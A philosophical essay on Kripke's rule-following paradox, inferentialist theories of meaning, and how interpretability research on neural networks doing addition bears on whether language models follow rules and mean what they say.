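She might reply that she learned a procedure and never had to guess a pattern from examples. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant *quount*. Quounting a heap is the same as counting it, unless the heap was made by joining two heaps and one of them had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. She could give a rule for the word "count", but the sceptic would then ask about the words in that rule. Carroll's Tortoise started a similar regress by asking for a further premise before each inference.

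She could also say that meaning plus is a basic mental state, which no other facts about her explain. Kripke admitted that this reply might be impossible to refute but called it desperate. It is unclear how a state of a finite mind could already contain the answers to infinitely many sums. The reply also doesn't help with artificial systems, since it provides no way to tell which of them are in that state.

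Addition is a simpler function than quaddition, and scientists prefer simple hypotheses. Kripke answered that simplicity helps us choose between hypotheses about a fact, whereas the sceptic denies that there is any fact about which function a speaker means. A defender can respond by making simplicity part of what meaning consists in, much as Lewis did with natural properties. On this view, a speaker means the simplest function that fits their use well enough, which favours plus over quus. But people make mistakes, so no simple function fits their use exactly, and the simplest function may be one that always gives 5. The theory therefore has to specify how many wrong answers to accept in return for a shorter definition. If it accepts too few, it implies that someone who often forgets to carry doesn't mean plus.

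### Dispositions and mistakes

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. In the same way, the woman was disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her. On the dispositional view, this disposition made it true that she meant plus. It is inconsistent with quus, even if her past answers are not.

Kripke's first objection is that a person's dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Her dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a function that gives the sum for numbers she can handle and 5 for all others. A dispositionalist may appeal to what she would say if she had a bigger brain and lived long enough. Kripke replied that nobody knows what she would say then, and that she might go insane. If we add the condition that she carries out her intention to add, we assume what we were trying to explain.

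A better reply is that she doesn't need a separate disposition for every sum. In column addition she adds two digits, writes down a digit, carries if necessary and moves one column to the left. A few such dispositions, applied repeatedly, determine an answer to every sum, which explains how something finite can cover infinitely many cases. However, she is also disposed to lose her place and to give up when she is tired. Her dispositions produce addition only if we count her disposition to carry and ignore her disposition to lose her place, and so far our only reason to do so is that we already take her to be adding.

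Errors raise the same difficulty. Suppose someone always answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say that they mean plus and keep making the same mistake, but on the dispositional view, they mean some other function and compute it correctly. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to this view come down to the difference between what a speaker *will* say, which is a matter of disposition, and what they *should* say, which the meaning of "plus" determines. A dispositionalist could appeal to what people would say after checking their work. This accounts for occasional slips, but some people also make mistakes when they check.

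### Agreement with other people

Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein a solution on which no fact about the woman makes it true that she means plus, but other people are entitled to say that she does if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. The teacher can likewise say that the pupil hasn't yet understood "add 2", because he writes 1004 where the rest of us write 1002. This solution allows for mistakes, since a speaker can feel entirely confident and still give answers that differ from everyone else's.

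A community, like a single speaker, has only ever added finitely many numbers, so the sceptic can ask whether its members mean plus or quus. Wright (1984) holds that a community ultimately does no better than a solitary speaker at securing objective meaning, though it may allow a thinner notion of correct and incorrect use. Everyone might also make the same slip in a long calculation. If agreement made an answer correct, the slip would be correct until someone noticed it, but whoever noticed it would say that everyone had been wrong all along. This counts against defining correctness as present agreement. It counts less against an account that lets later verdicts overrule earlier ones, but such an account still has to explain what makes the later verdict better.

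### Grasping a rule without interpreting it

The sceptic's argument comes from section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations*, which states the paradox that no rule could determine what to do, because any action can be made to accord with it. In a 1984 paper, the philosopher John McDowell pointed out that Wittgenstein goes on to call this a misunderstanding. Wittgenstein writes that the argument shows "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", and McDowell takes this to be the point of the section. The paradox arises only if understanding a rule always means choosing an interpretation of it. Each interpretation would then be another set of words or images that itself needs interpreting.

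A hiker who has learned to use signposts comes to one with an arrow pointing right. The hiker sees the arrow and turns right, without choosing between this interpretation and one on which arrows show the way from point to tail. This response isn't just a disposition. A strong wind might also make the hiker turn right, but that turn can't be a correct or incorrect response to the arrow. McDowell thinks the hiker can follow the signpost, or fail to, because there is a custom of using signposts. He doesn't think we should try to explain the custom in terms that leave out correctness.

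McDowell's reading stops the regress without relying on a rule that nobody could misread. Critics may complain that it describes rule-following without explaining it, since "custom" already means more than what people usually do. The complaint seems fair when the rule-follower is a machine. Training gives a network dispositions to respond to signs, but McDowell doesn't say what else the network would need to take part in a custom.

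### Regulism and regularism

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), named the two views that the argument rules out. Regulism is the view that all norms are explicit rules, so that an action is correct if some rule permits it. But people can apply a rule correctly or incorrectly. If telling which requires another rule, the same regress begins as with counting marbles.

Regularism is the view that norms are patterns in what people do, and that an action is correct if it continues the pattern. This avoids the regress, but any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns. For example, the formula 2*n* gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10. The formula

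2*n* + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)/24

gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 11, because the added term is zero for the first four numbers and 1 for the fifth. Changing the 24 to another number produces a different continuation, so whatever the pupil writes next continues *some* pattern, and he can't go wrong. A regularist who replies that only one of these patterns counts needs a reason, and the behaviour doesn't provide one. The weather station's R has the same problem. Over ten years it rose with rain and with falling pressure, and on a dry morning with low pressure it breaks one pattern by continuing the other.

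Brandom concludes that explicit rules depend on norms already implicit in practice, in how people treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. A pattern in those reactions isn't enough to determine what counts as correct, because people have corrected one another only finitely many times, and those corrections fit more than one pattern.

This argument threatens some foundationalists more than others. Peacocke and Boghossian avoid the regress by holding that thinkers follow their basic rules without consulting them. But if following a rule is a disposition, they have to explain why some of a thinker's dispositions are mistakes. Williams can say that the most reasonable interpretation is that the woman means plus, because quaddition is a bad concept for counting apples or money. This gives the right answer, but only because Williams takes facts about what is reasonable as basic.

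### A network that adds on a clock

Kripke's sceptic allowed evidence from inside the speaker's head, but nobody can identify a rule of arithmetic by examining a brain. Researchers can, however, inspect every weight of a neural network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small network added numbers on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, where 100 + 20 = 7. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with only one layer.

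The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It quickly learned the answers to those but got most of the others wrong. At this stage it was rather like Wittgenstein's pupil, who gives the right answer in every case the teacher has covered and a different one elsewhere. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, the network's accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%.

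The mechanism that Nanda and colleagues found uses angles. For some whole number *k*, the network represents *a* by the sine and cosine of the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and does the same for *b*. It then combines them by means of the formula

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

together with the matching formula for sines. Each possible answer *c* gets the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum on the clock. One value of *k* isn't very precise. When *k* is 14, the correct answer scores 1, but the numbers next to it still score 0.71. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the solution as doing the same addition on several circles that turn at different speeds. This network used five, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all count equally, the correct answer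 has a total score of 5, and its neighbours score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's computation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five main frequencies, but slightly better than before when they removed the others.

Inspecting this network largely settles which function it computes. It accepts only 113 numbers, so there are no larger, untested numbers on which it could turn out to compute something like quus. Inspection also shows, as the answers alone could not, that the network doesn't look up its answers in a table. Other networks can do the same sums by a different mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings led networks to learn different circuits for the task.

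But the weights don't determine which numbers the network is adding, because its inputs are arbitrary symbols. Suppose we take the symbol for 1 to mean 2, the symbol for 2 to mean 4, and so on, doubling every number on the clock. The network's answers are still correct, because 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*). Multiplying by any other number from 1 to 112 works equally well, so there are 112 readings on which it adds perfectly. We choose the ordinary reading because of how we use the symbols.

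The weights also don't settle some disagreements about what counts as a mistake. Nanda and colleagues found that the network formed its clock mechanism before its accuracy on new sums suddenly rose. The rise came while training was removing the parts that had memorized answers. In the interval, we could describe the network as an adder that made mistakes because of leftover memorized material, or as a memorizer with an unused adder inside it, and both descriptions would fit every weight and output.

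### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. All three represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line, from small numbers to large ones, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position on the circle that repeats every 10 corresponds to its last digit. The models combine the helices of the two numbers into a helix for the sum and produce the answer from it.

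To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, then replaced the model's internal state for that number with the state the helix formula predicted for the original number. This restored about 86% as much support for the original answer as putting back the original state did. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the model's state, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

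Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, on which models do arithmetic using a collection of rules of thumb and no definite algorithm. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified separate circuits for different digit positions, confirmed their effects by intervening on them, and stated that there was still no unified understanding of how models do arithmetic.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. One path in the model estimates the answer as somewhere near 92, while another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The component for a final 6 and a final 9 also works outside arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical observations that each lasted about 39 minutes, it helped the model predict that one starting at minute 6 would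 end at minute 45.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them. This is one example from an older model, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur. But it illustrates what is wrong with regulism, because the rule that Claude stated isn't the one that produced its answer. The mechanism is a better guide to what Claude will say about other sums, though the stated rule is a good reason to accept 95. People do something similar when they remember that 6 + 9 is 15 but justify it by counting.

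### Which answers are mistakes

GPT-J got 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong. We could also say that it made no mistakes and computed a function that differs from addition for 1,950 pairs of numbers. The same weights produced all the answers, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer the first description. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran their intervention tests only on problems that the model could solve, to reduce noise. That is a sensible way to find out how a model adds, but it means that they used addition to sort the answers before they looked for the mechanism behind the correct ones. The tests therefore don't independently establish that the helix mechanism computes sums and that the wrong answers come from something disturbing it.

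Kripke made a similar point about machines in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs. Every physical machine eventually breaks down, so its outputs never match multiplication for all numbers. They may match "nultiplication" just as well, a function that gives the product for numbers below some enormous limit and zero above it. Saying that the machine would multiply if it never malfunctioned doesn't settle which function it computes, because a malfunction is a failure to do what the machine is supposed to do. The same event can be a malfunction in a multiplier and normal operation in a nultiplier. Burgess explains that we rarely notice this problem with ordinary computers because their designers intended them to run particular programs.

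Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a physical system can compute a particular function without circularity. His example is a wire that passes on however many electrical pulses it receives. Physical laws guarantee that it does so under normal conditions, so it computes the identity function, whose output always equals its input.

Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, imagines a wire that transmits nothing when it receives more than 10 pulses. People on Earth consider it a limited identity device. People on another planet use it for "quidentity", which is the same as identity up to 10 and gives 0 for larger numbers, and they find that it works perfectly. Physics explains why the wire stops conducting, but not whether stopping is an error.

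Only some functions fit the wire. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued against Hilary Putnam's claim that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A system implements an automaton only if its parts have the right causal connections, including for inputs it never receives. This excludes most descriptions of the wire and of GPT-J. But identity and quidentity both match everything the wire does or would do. They differ only in whether its silence after 11 pulses counts as a fault.

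Ramos-Díaz argues that no physical system follows a definite mathematical rule because of its physical properties alone. Since people do follow such rules, he concludes that human reasoning must go beyond anything merely physical. His claim about physical systems is convincing if it concerns only what goes on inside the system. But his conclusion about human reasoning assumes that what makes a person an adder lies within the person and doesn't depend on others. Someone who starts from practices denies this. On their view, the woman who says 125 and the wire both need something outside them to make one answer a mistake, but the woman, unlike the wire, takes part in the practice that supplies it.

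It is less clear who sets the standard of correctness for GPT-J than for the network Nanda and colleagues built to add, because GPT-J's developers trained it to predict text. If a web page shows a child's homework with "36 + 59 = 85", then 85 is the correct prediction even though the sum is 95. An account that bases content on what training selected for would still have to explain whether the standard is accurate prediction or correct addition.

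Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, show that something like quus can also arise in practice. They tested addition in models trained on numbers up to a certain length. The models were almost always right within that range, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. Six methods for helping models generalize delayed the collapse to longer numbers in many cases, but none removed it. Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had learned the rule would get worse gradually as numbers became longer, so they count the sudden collapse as a failure to learn addition. The collapse is good evidence about what the models will do, but calling it a failure assumes that they were supposed to add the longer numbers too.

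Because success on any finite test fits many rules, Barman and colleagues recommend testing whether a model can turn a word problem into a general formula and then apply it to new numbers. This would help predict the model's answers to other problems, but the sceptic can still ask what the plus sign in the formula means. They also note that other people go on correcting a speaker in new cases, while a benchmark test compares a model's answers with a fixed list of past judgments. This difference is partly due to the test, since people also dispute a model's sums in everyday use, and its developers can train it further on their objections.

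## Meaning from a shared practice of giving reasons

Unlike the wire, the woman who answers 125 can give a reason for her answer if someone challenges it, and she can take the answer back if the reason turns out to be bad. Some philosophers think that exchanges like this give sentences and beliefs their content. On their view, people can challenge any claim or rule, including the rules they normally use to assess the others, as long as they don't challenge everything at once.

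### Observation without a foundation

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Wilfrid Sellars rejected the idea that observation reports presuppose no other knowledge and that all other claims about the world must ultimately be judged by them. He called this idea, which many empiricists have held, the Myth of the Given. It is appealing because, if every claim needs a reason, observation seems the natural place to stop. Someone who looks at a lawn and reports that it is green doesn't infer this from anything.

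Sellars pointed out that the usual theories of sensation combined three claims that can't all be true: having a sensation of red is a way of knowing that something is red, the ability to have sensations is inborn, and the ability to know that something is red has to be learned. A newborn baby has sensations before it can classify anything. Sellars concluded that a sensation isn't itself knowledge, though nobody could see that a lawn is green without having one.

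A reliable response isn't enough for knowledge either. A thermometer responds reliably to warmth, but it doesn't know that the room is warm. Sellars requires the speaker to recognize that the report is reliable. For Jones to know by looking that the lawn is green, he must know that in normal light his saying "this is green" is a good sign that something green is there. So his knowledge of this particular fact depends on general knowledge.

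This seems to start a regress, since Jones could have learned that his reports are reliable only from earlier observations. Sellars replies that the young Jones said "green" in front of green things, but this did not yet express knowledge. The adult Jones can remember those occasions and use them as evidence that his reports are reliable. For Sellars, calling a state knowledge places it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing what is going on in someone's head.

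Observations therefore support general claims, which in turn support our trust in observations. A weather station can use its rain gauge to check its forecasts, and later use forecasts and the neighbours' gauges to detect a leak in its own. Sellars thinks that empirical knowledge is rational because it is "a self-correcting enterprise" of this sort, not because it has a foundation. He still grants that observation reports support other claims in a way that those claims don't support them. Philosophers disagree about how much empiricism this leaves. Robert Brandom reads the essay as an attempt to dismantle empiricism, a reading that John McDowell rejects in *Why is Sellars's essay called "empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*.

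Sellars also took "*Rot* means red" to convey that "rot" plays the same role in German as "red" plays in English, just as "*und* means and" conveys that "und" plays the role of "and". On his view, the sentence doesn't report a relation between a German word and a colour, though it looks as if it does. The role of "red" may include a good deal of knowledge about lighting and how people see.

### What stands fast because of how people act

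Ludwig Wittgenstein spent much of his last year and a half asking where reasons end. His notes, published in 1969 as *On Certainty*, respond to G. E. Moore, who had held up his hands in a lecture and claimed to know that they existed. Wittgenstein thought "know" was the wrong word. Moore was at least as certain of having hands as of any evidence he could offer for it, so his claim did not rest on any investigation.

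Wittgenstein compared propositions such as "the earth is old" to the hinges of a door, which have to stay put if the door is to turn. A historian dating a letter doesn't check whether the earth existed a hundred years ago, and someone who seriously doubted it couldn't date letters at all. He held that justification ends in how we act, not in propositions that strike us as obviously true. Children pick up the belief that the earth is old by learning history and hearing about their grandparents, not as a separate lesson.

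Wittgenstein thought that what we hold certain can change, and compared it to a riverbed, which guides the water but also shifts over time. In his notes he treated it as certain that nobody had ever been on the moon, and people first walked there the year the notes were published. But he added that the bank is partly hard rock, which changes imperceptibly or not at all. So *On Certainty* gives only limited support to the idea that every rule is open to revision. It does offer another reason why some rules stay fixed. Dunn argued that nobody could reason their way out of modus ponens, whereas Wittgenstein would say that our other activities hold it in place.

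### Commitments and entitlements

Brandom combines these ideas in a theory of content. In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice* (2015), he complains that people who use logic and decision theory take the contents of beliefs and desires as given and only work out which combinations are rational. For example, a theorist had to list rain as an event to apply Savage's theorem. Brandom thinks interpretationism does better, because an interpreter has to consider what a sentence follows from and what follows from it. He accepts interpretability as a test of whether people are giving reasons, but wants to explain what giving reasons consists in.

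His explanation starts with what people do when they make a claim. They take on a commitment. They become responsible for what follows from it and, if someone asks, for showing that they are entitled to it. Commitment and entitlement can come apart, as when someone makes a claim on a hunch. Three relations between claims then matter most:

- **Commitment-preserving inference.** Anyone committed to one claim is also committed to another. If all the yachts in a harbour are sloops, a woman who claims that the yacht *John B.* is in the harbour is committed to its being a sloop, whether she knows it or not.
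- **Entitlement-preserving inference.** Entitlement to one claim gives some entitlement to another, without committing anyone to it. A falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, but someone can accept that the barometer is falling and wait to see.
- **Incompatibility.** Commitment to one claim rules out entitlement to another. Nobody can be entitled to "it stayed dry all day" while committed to "it rained at three".

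Brandom lists six relations, some of which concern how people deal with one another. He claims that any practice with all six would be similar enough to ours for us to converse with its participants.

Most of these inferences don't depend on logical form. "Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia, so Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh" is a good inference because of what "west" and "east" mean. Such inferences are called material inferences. Brandom, following Sellars, thinks this one works without the added premise "if one place is west of another, the second is east of the first", though a logician might call it incomplete. Carroll's Tortoise showed that some inferences have to work without an added premise.

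On this view, logical words let people state the inferences they already make. Someone who says "if he is German, he is cruel" has turned a prejudice into a claim, so others can ask for evidence. Brandom can therefore accept that the bad inference helped to give "boche" its content and still condemn the word. He also doesn't need a short list of constitutive rules that are beyond criticism.

### Keeping score

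Participants in a conversation keep track of everyone's commitments and entitlements, including their own. Brandom calls this scorekeeping. Suppose Ana and Ben work at the weather station. Ben knows that a sprinkler next to the rain gauge was on all afternoon and that the shed roof leaks whenever it rains. Ana knows neither. The table follows a short conversation between them.

| Move | Ana's commitments, on Ben's score | Her entitlement, on Ben's score | Ana's own score for herself |
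|---|---|---|---|
| Ana claims that it rained this afternoon | It rained; the shed floor got wet | In doubt, because of the sprinkler | Committed to rain and entitled to it |
| Ben asks how she knows | The same | The same | Owes a reason |
| Ana answers that there are 4 mm of water in the gauge | Also: there is water in the gauge | Entitled to the claim about the gauge, but not to rain | Entitled to both |
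| Ben mentions the sprinkler | The same | The same | Entitled to the claim about the gauge, but no longer to rain |
| Ana accepts this and withdraws her claim about rain | There is water in the gauge; the sprinkler was on | Entitled to both | Entitled to both |

The two scores already differ after the first move. Ben counts the wet shed floor among Ana's commitments, although she has never thought about the shed. Withdrawing her claim doesn't commit Ana to saying that it didn't rain, since it may have rained even if the sprinkler ran. If someone asks her about the sprinkler, she can refer them to Ben, who is now responsible for that claim.

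For Brandom, the content of a sentence is roughly how it changes any score. Here "it rained" added two commitments to Ben's score for Ana. If she had already claimed that the afternoon was dry, the same sentence would have left her with two incompatible commitments and no entitlement to either. According to Brandom (2018), understanding a claim means knowing what it commits the speaker to, what would entitle them to it, and what is incompatible with it.

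Brandom introduces truth last. In *Making It Explicit* he adapts a theory by Dorothy Grover, Joseph Camp and Nuel Belnap, on which "that's true" works rather like a pronoun. If Ana claims that it rained and Ben replies "that's true", he makes the same claim himself, and "that" takes its content from her sentence. So someone who calls a claim true attributes a commitment to someone else and takes it on too. The word "true" is most useful when repeating the claims would be impractical, as in "everything in last year's log is true". Someone who says that Ana *knows* it rained does both of these things and also attributes to her an entitlement to the commitment.

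Brandom treats reference in a similar way. Suppose Ana claims that the man in the yellow coat left the sprinkler on. Ben knows that this man is her landlord, but Ana doesn't. Ben can report that Ana claims, *of her landlord*, that he left it on. The report attributes a commitment to Ana but describes its object in a way that only Ben accepts. His listeners also learn from it whom to ask to find out whether she is right. For Brandom, talk about what a belief is about serves this purpose, and no relation of reference has to exist before people start to reason.

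### Whether a whole community can be wrong

Suppose the afternoon was dry, but nobody ever finds out about the sprinkler, and everyone at the station agrees forever that it rained. They are still wrong. Wright's objection to communal accounts was that a community's agreement can't make an answer correct any more than a single speaker's confidence can.

Brandom distinguishes correctness from agreement. All scorekeepers distinguish what other people take to be true from what *is* true, as far as they can tell, and they can apply this distinction to everyone at once, including their own past selves. The claim that it rained also differs in content from the claim that everyone agrees that it rained. "There have never been any people" is incompatible with the second claim but not the first, so anyone who treated the two as equivalent would draw the wrong inferences. Wu (2022), in *Robert Brandom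 on Semantics and the Objectivity of Conceptual Norms*, calls this a social-perspectival account of objectivity.

This shows that people who give reasons have the idea of a truth beyond agreement, but it doesn't explain what makes one perspective better than another. The Topos Institute's *Responsible mathematics and metaphors of semantics* (2023) explains that Brandom's later work compares the use of concepts to common law. A judge has to decide which earlier rulings count as precedents and present them as gradually revealing a principle. Later judges may reject any such account.

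The comparison fits some changes in science. We say that physicists who held early theories of the atom were wrong about electrons. We could likewise say that chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly released by burning, were wrong about oxygen, but instead we say that phlogiston doesn't exist. The Topos Institute takes this to show that reference depends partly on which predecessors we choose to see as talking about the same thing as us. That is plausible for "phlogiston". It is much less plausible that a later ruling could affect whether it rained on a certain afternoon, which scorekeepers can better check by looking at the shed floor.

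### Circular norms and unshared meanings

Brandom explains norms by what people treat as correct. But people can be right or wrong to treat something as correct. If treating something as correct is only a disposition to approve of it, his account becomes a form of regularism, the view he rejected because behaviour fits too many patterns. If it is more than that, he seems to be explaining norms in terms of norms. In *Pragmatics, Pittsburgh style* (2008), Daniel Laurier asks how far Brandom's account avoids this circularity, as he intends it to.

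Brandom accepts that there are norms all the way down. He wants to explain *content*, without assuming it, in terms of commitments and entitlements, which he doesn't try to reduce to anything non-normative. This avoids the circle, but his account then depends heavily on those two notions. Laurier, in *How Normative Is Brandom's Inferentialism?*, argues that they can't be analogous to obligation and permission, as Brandom claims, and doubts that commitment is normative at all. The two pairs certainly differ in one respect, since in standard logics of obligation whatever is obligatory is also permitted, but Ana was committed to rain without being entitled to it. Brandom's reply also limits what studies of machines can show, because if no list of non-normative facts amounts to being committed, measurements of a network's behaviour can't by themselves establish that it has commitments.

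Another objection is that hardly any two people would mean the same thing by a sentence. Ben infers from "it rained" that the shed floor is wet, and Ana doesn't. If a sentence's content depends on everything that follows from it, and what follows depends on what else a person believes, then Ben and Ana mean different things by "it rained" and can't disagree about whether it did.

Brandom has two answers. First, the inferences that matter are those that people *ought* to make, and these can be the same for everyone. The woman in the harbour is committed to the *John B.* being a sloop even if she doesn't know that all the yachts there are sloops. Second, people can communicate without agreeing about every inference, as long as they can move between their own score and someone else's. If a child says that the witch at the end of the street has a new cat, a neighbour who doesn't believe in witches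 still learns that the woman who lives there has a new cat.

These answers explain how conversation succeeds, but they don't provide a boundary between a word's meaning and everyone's beliefs about the world, and Brandom doesn't think there is one. So for practical purposes, two speakers share a meaning to the extent that they can keep track of each other's commitments and entitlements. This may be enough for a word like "rain", but it makes the content of a belief less precise than most theories of content assume.

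### Whether language models take part

A user can keep score on a language model much as Ben does on Ana. If the model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the user can object that the capital is Canberra, and the model will usually withdraw the claim and stop drawing conclusions from it. Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that the model is really participating in the practice of giving reasons. Model outputs support some inferences and exclude others, and people rely on them and correct them.

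Leighton also thinks the participation is limited. Models are "norm-sensitive", because they adjust to standards of correctness, but not "norm-responsible", because they don't recognize their claims as commitments of their own. In a new conversation, a model may repeat the same mistake. Leighton thinks storing earlier conversations wouldn't solve this, because a system can retrieve an old claim without feeling any need to reconcile it with a new one.

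We can test whether a model resolves conflicts among its own claims and then sticks to the result. But Leighton also requires self-awareness, which is harder to justify on Brandom's theory, because Ben could hold Ana to a commitment she hadn't noticed.

A sentence's inferential role may not be enough to make it about the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, describe an AND-gate, a circuit whose output is on only when both inputs are on. Its behavior fits the rules for "and", but it may only be switching a lamp. They argue that the rules give a word the meaning *and* only if the items it connects already have propositional content. The weather station's state S raised the same problem.

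Leighton answers that people connect the sentences with the world. A map of Pittsburgh doesn't change when a new street opens, but people who use it find the mistake and have to correct it. On this view, a sentence is about the world if people are entitled to treat it as about the world, within a practice of withdrawing it when observation contradicts it. A model's sentences can meet this condition even if the model observes nothing.

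### Names, old and new

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. He distinguishes what gives a mental state its content from what makes someone's use of a word meaningful. Using a word meaningfully is easier than having a mental state with content, because speakers can rely on a language that already exists.

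Grindrod borrows an account of names from the philosopher Gareth Evans. For each name, a community has a naming practice, a body of information that it associates with the name's bearer. Producers deal with the bearer directly, as Aristotle's students did, and so can add to this information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", who gets the information from others but can still use the name to talk about him. Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. They store a great deal of the information associated with names, and can often tell whether a name belongs to a person, a place or an organization.

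Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice. Grindrod drops this condition, so critics can fairly say that he has left out the most disputed step. He suggests that later conversation could settle which of two people called Barbara a sentence is about. His claim that models are *only* consumers fits models that process nothing but text. A model that also processes photographs or instrument readings has other sources of information about some of the things it names.

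Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the more modest idea that models pass on human writing, as libraries and printing presses do. A photocopy of "Shakespeare was born in 1564" is meaningful even though the copier has no beliefs or intentions. The copy gets its meaning from the original, even if the page blew into the machine by accident.

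But a language model also writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald first consider a program that picks single words at random from human texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happens to produce a sentence, the sentence means nothing, because its words came together by chance. They then consider a program that replaces the names in real sentences with other names. It might produce "Plato was born in 1564", which is new and false but meaningful. This program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence, so the new sentence inherits its structure as well as its words from human texts.

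They think that models also inherit intelligibility, the property of being understandable to a person according to the conventions of the language. As rough evidence, they point out that models trained on intelligible text mostly produce intelligible text, and that a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

New names are harder to explain by inheritance. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up an unrelated name and state true facts about the person under that name. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him before, so it can't have inherited that reference. An even clearer case would be a model that draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its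 parts, because those parts didn't exist before.

Human intentions might supply the reference at some other point, but Lederman and Mahowald find a problem with each candidate:

- Feedback from human raters can't be essential, because models without it also produce apparently meaningful text.
- The developers may have built the model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if this made the same text meaningless.
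- The user's intentions would be missing if a random process happened to produce the same prompt.
- Readers' interpretations are the most promising candidate, but they threaten to make too much meaningful. If a frog croaked something like "rain" only on nights before rain, listeners could learn about the weather from it, but the frog wouldn't be speaking English.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues that ChatGPT's output gets its meaning from its developers' intentions. It compares ChatGPT to a thermostat, whose display can be true because people designed it to show the temperature. It denies that models inherit the reference of names as human speakers do, since training uses people's posts only as data about sequences of words. Some of its evidence is weak because it comes from ChatGPT's descriptions of its own workings.

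There is no puzzle if models have beliefs and intentions, because a model could then intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count new names as some evidence for an interpretationist view of models. They also have some sympathy for the possibility that made-up names in model outputs don't refer. This possibility seems less strange if we think of scorekeeping. Little depends on whether the name refers until a user guesses "Robespierre" and starts to draw conclusions about him, which gives the name a use.

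### The case that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that none of this text means anything, whether the names in it are old or new. They hold that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that. Most people would still judge that she said something false. Her intention seems to settle what she said, although nobody recognized it. The intention needn't be a conscious plan. It is enough that her concept of the animal, not of the sports equipment, led her to say "bat".

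This is a good objection to any theory on which listeners decide what a speaker means. It is less of a problem for Brandom, because Sita's commitments depend on what her claim follows from and what follows from it. She is prepared to infer that the thing in the window is alive and to call an animal rescue service. If a model wrote the same sentence and then recommended thick gloves and a cardboard box, a scorekeeper would have the same reason to conclude that "bat" meant the animal.

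Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by arguing that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the first step. As Grindrod explains, a transformer then repeatedly adjusts each word's vector based on the words around it, so "bat" can end up with different vectors in a text about caves and a text about cricket. This difference doesn't prove that the model has a concept of either kind of bat, but it removes one reason for denying that it does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a system trained to predict pieces of text could at most have beliefs and intentions about pieces of text. Grindrod replies that the best way to predict words may be to keep track of what influences people's choice of words, including what the words mean.

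Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies are meaningful, but deny that models preserve meaning as copiers do. They imagine English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on statistically identical text in English\* would have the same weights and produce the same outputs, so they conclude that the model isn't sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whether the original was in English or English\*, and its copies would mean whatever the originals meant. If photocopies can get their meaning this way, it is unclear why the model's outputs can't.

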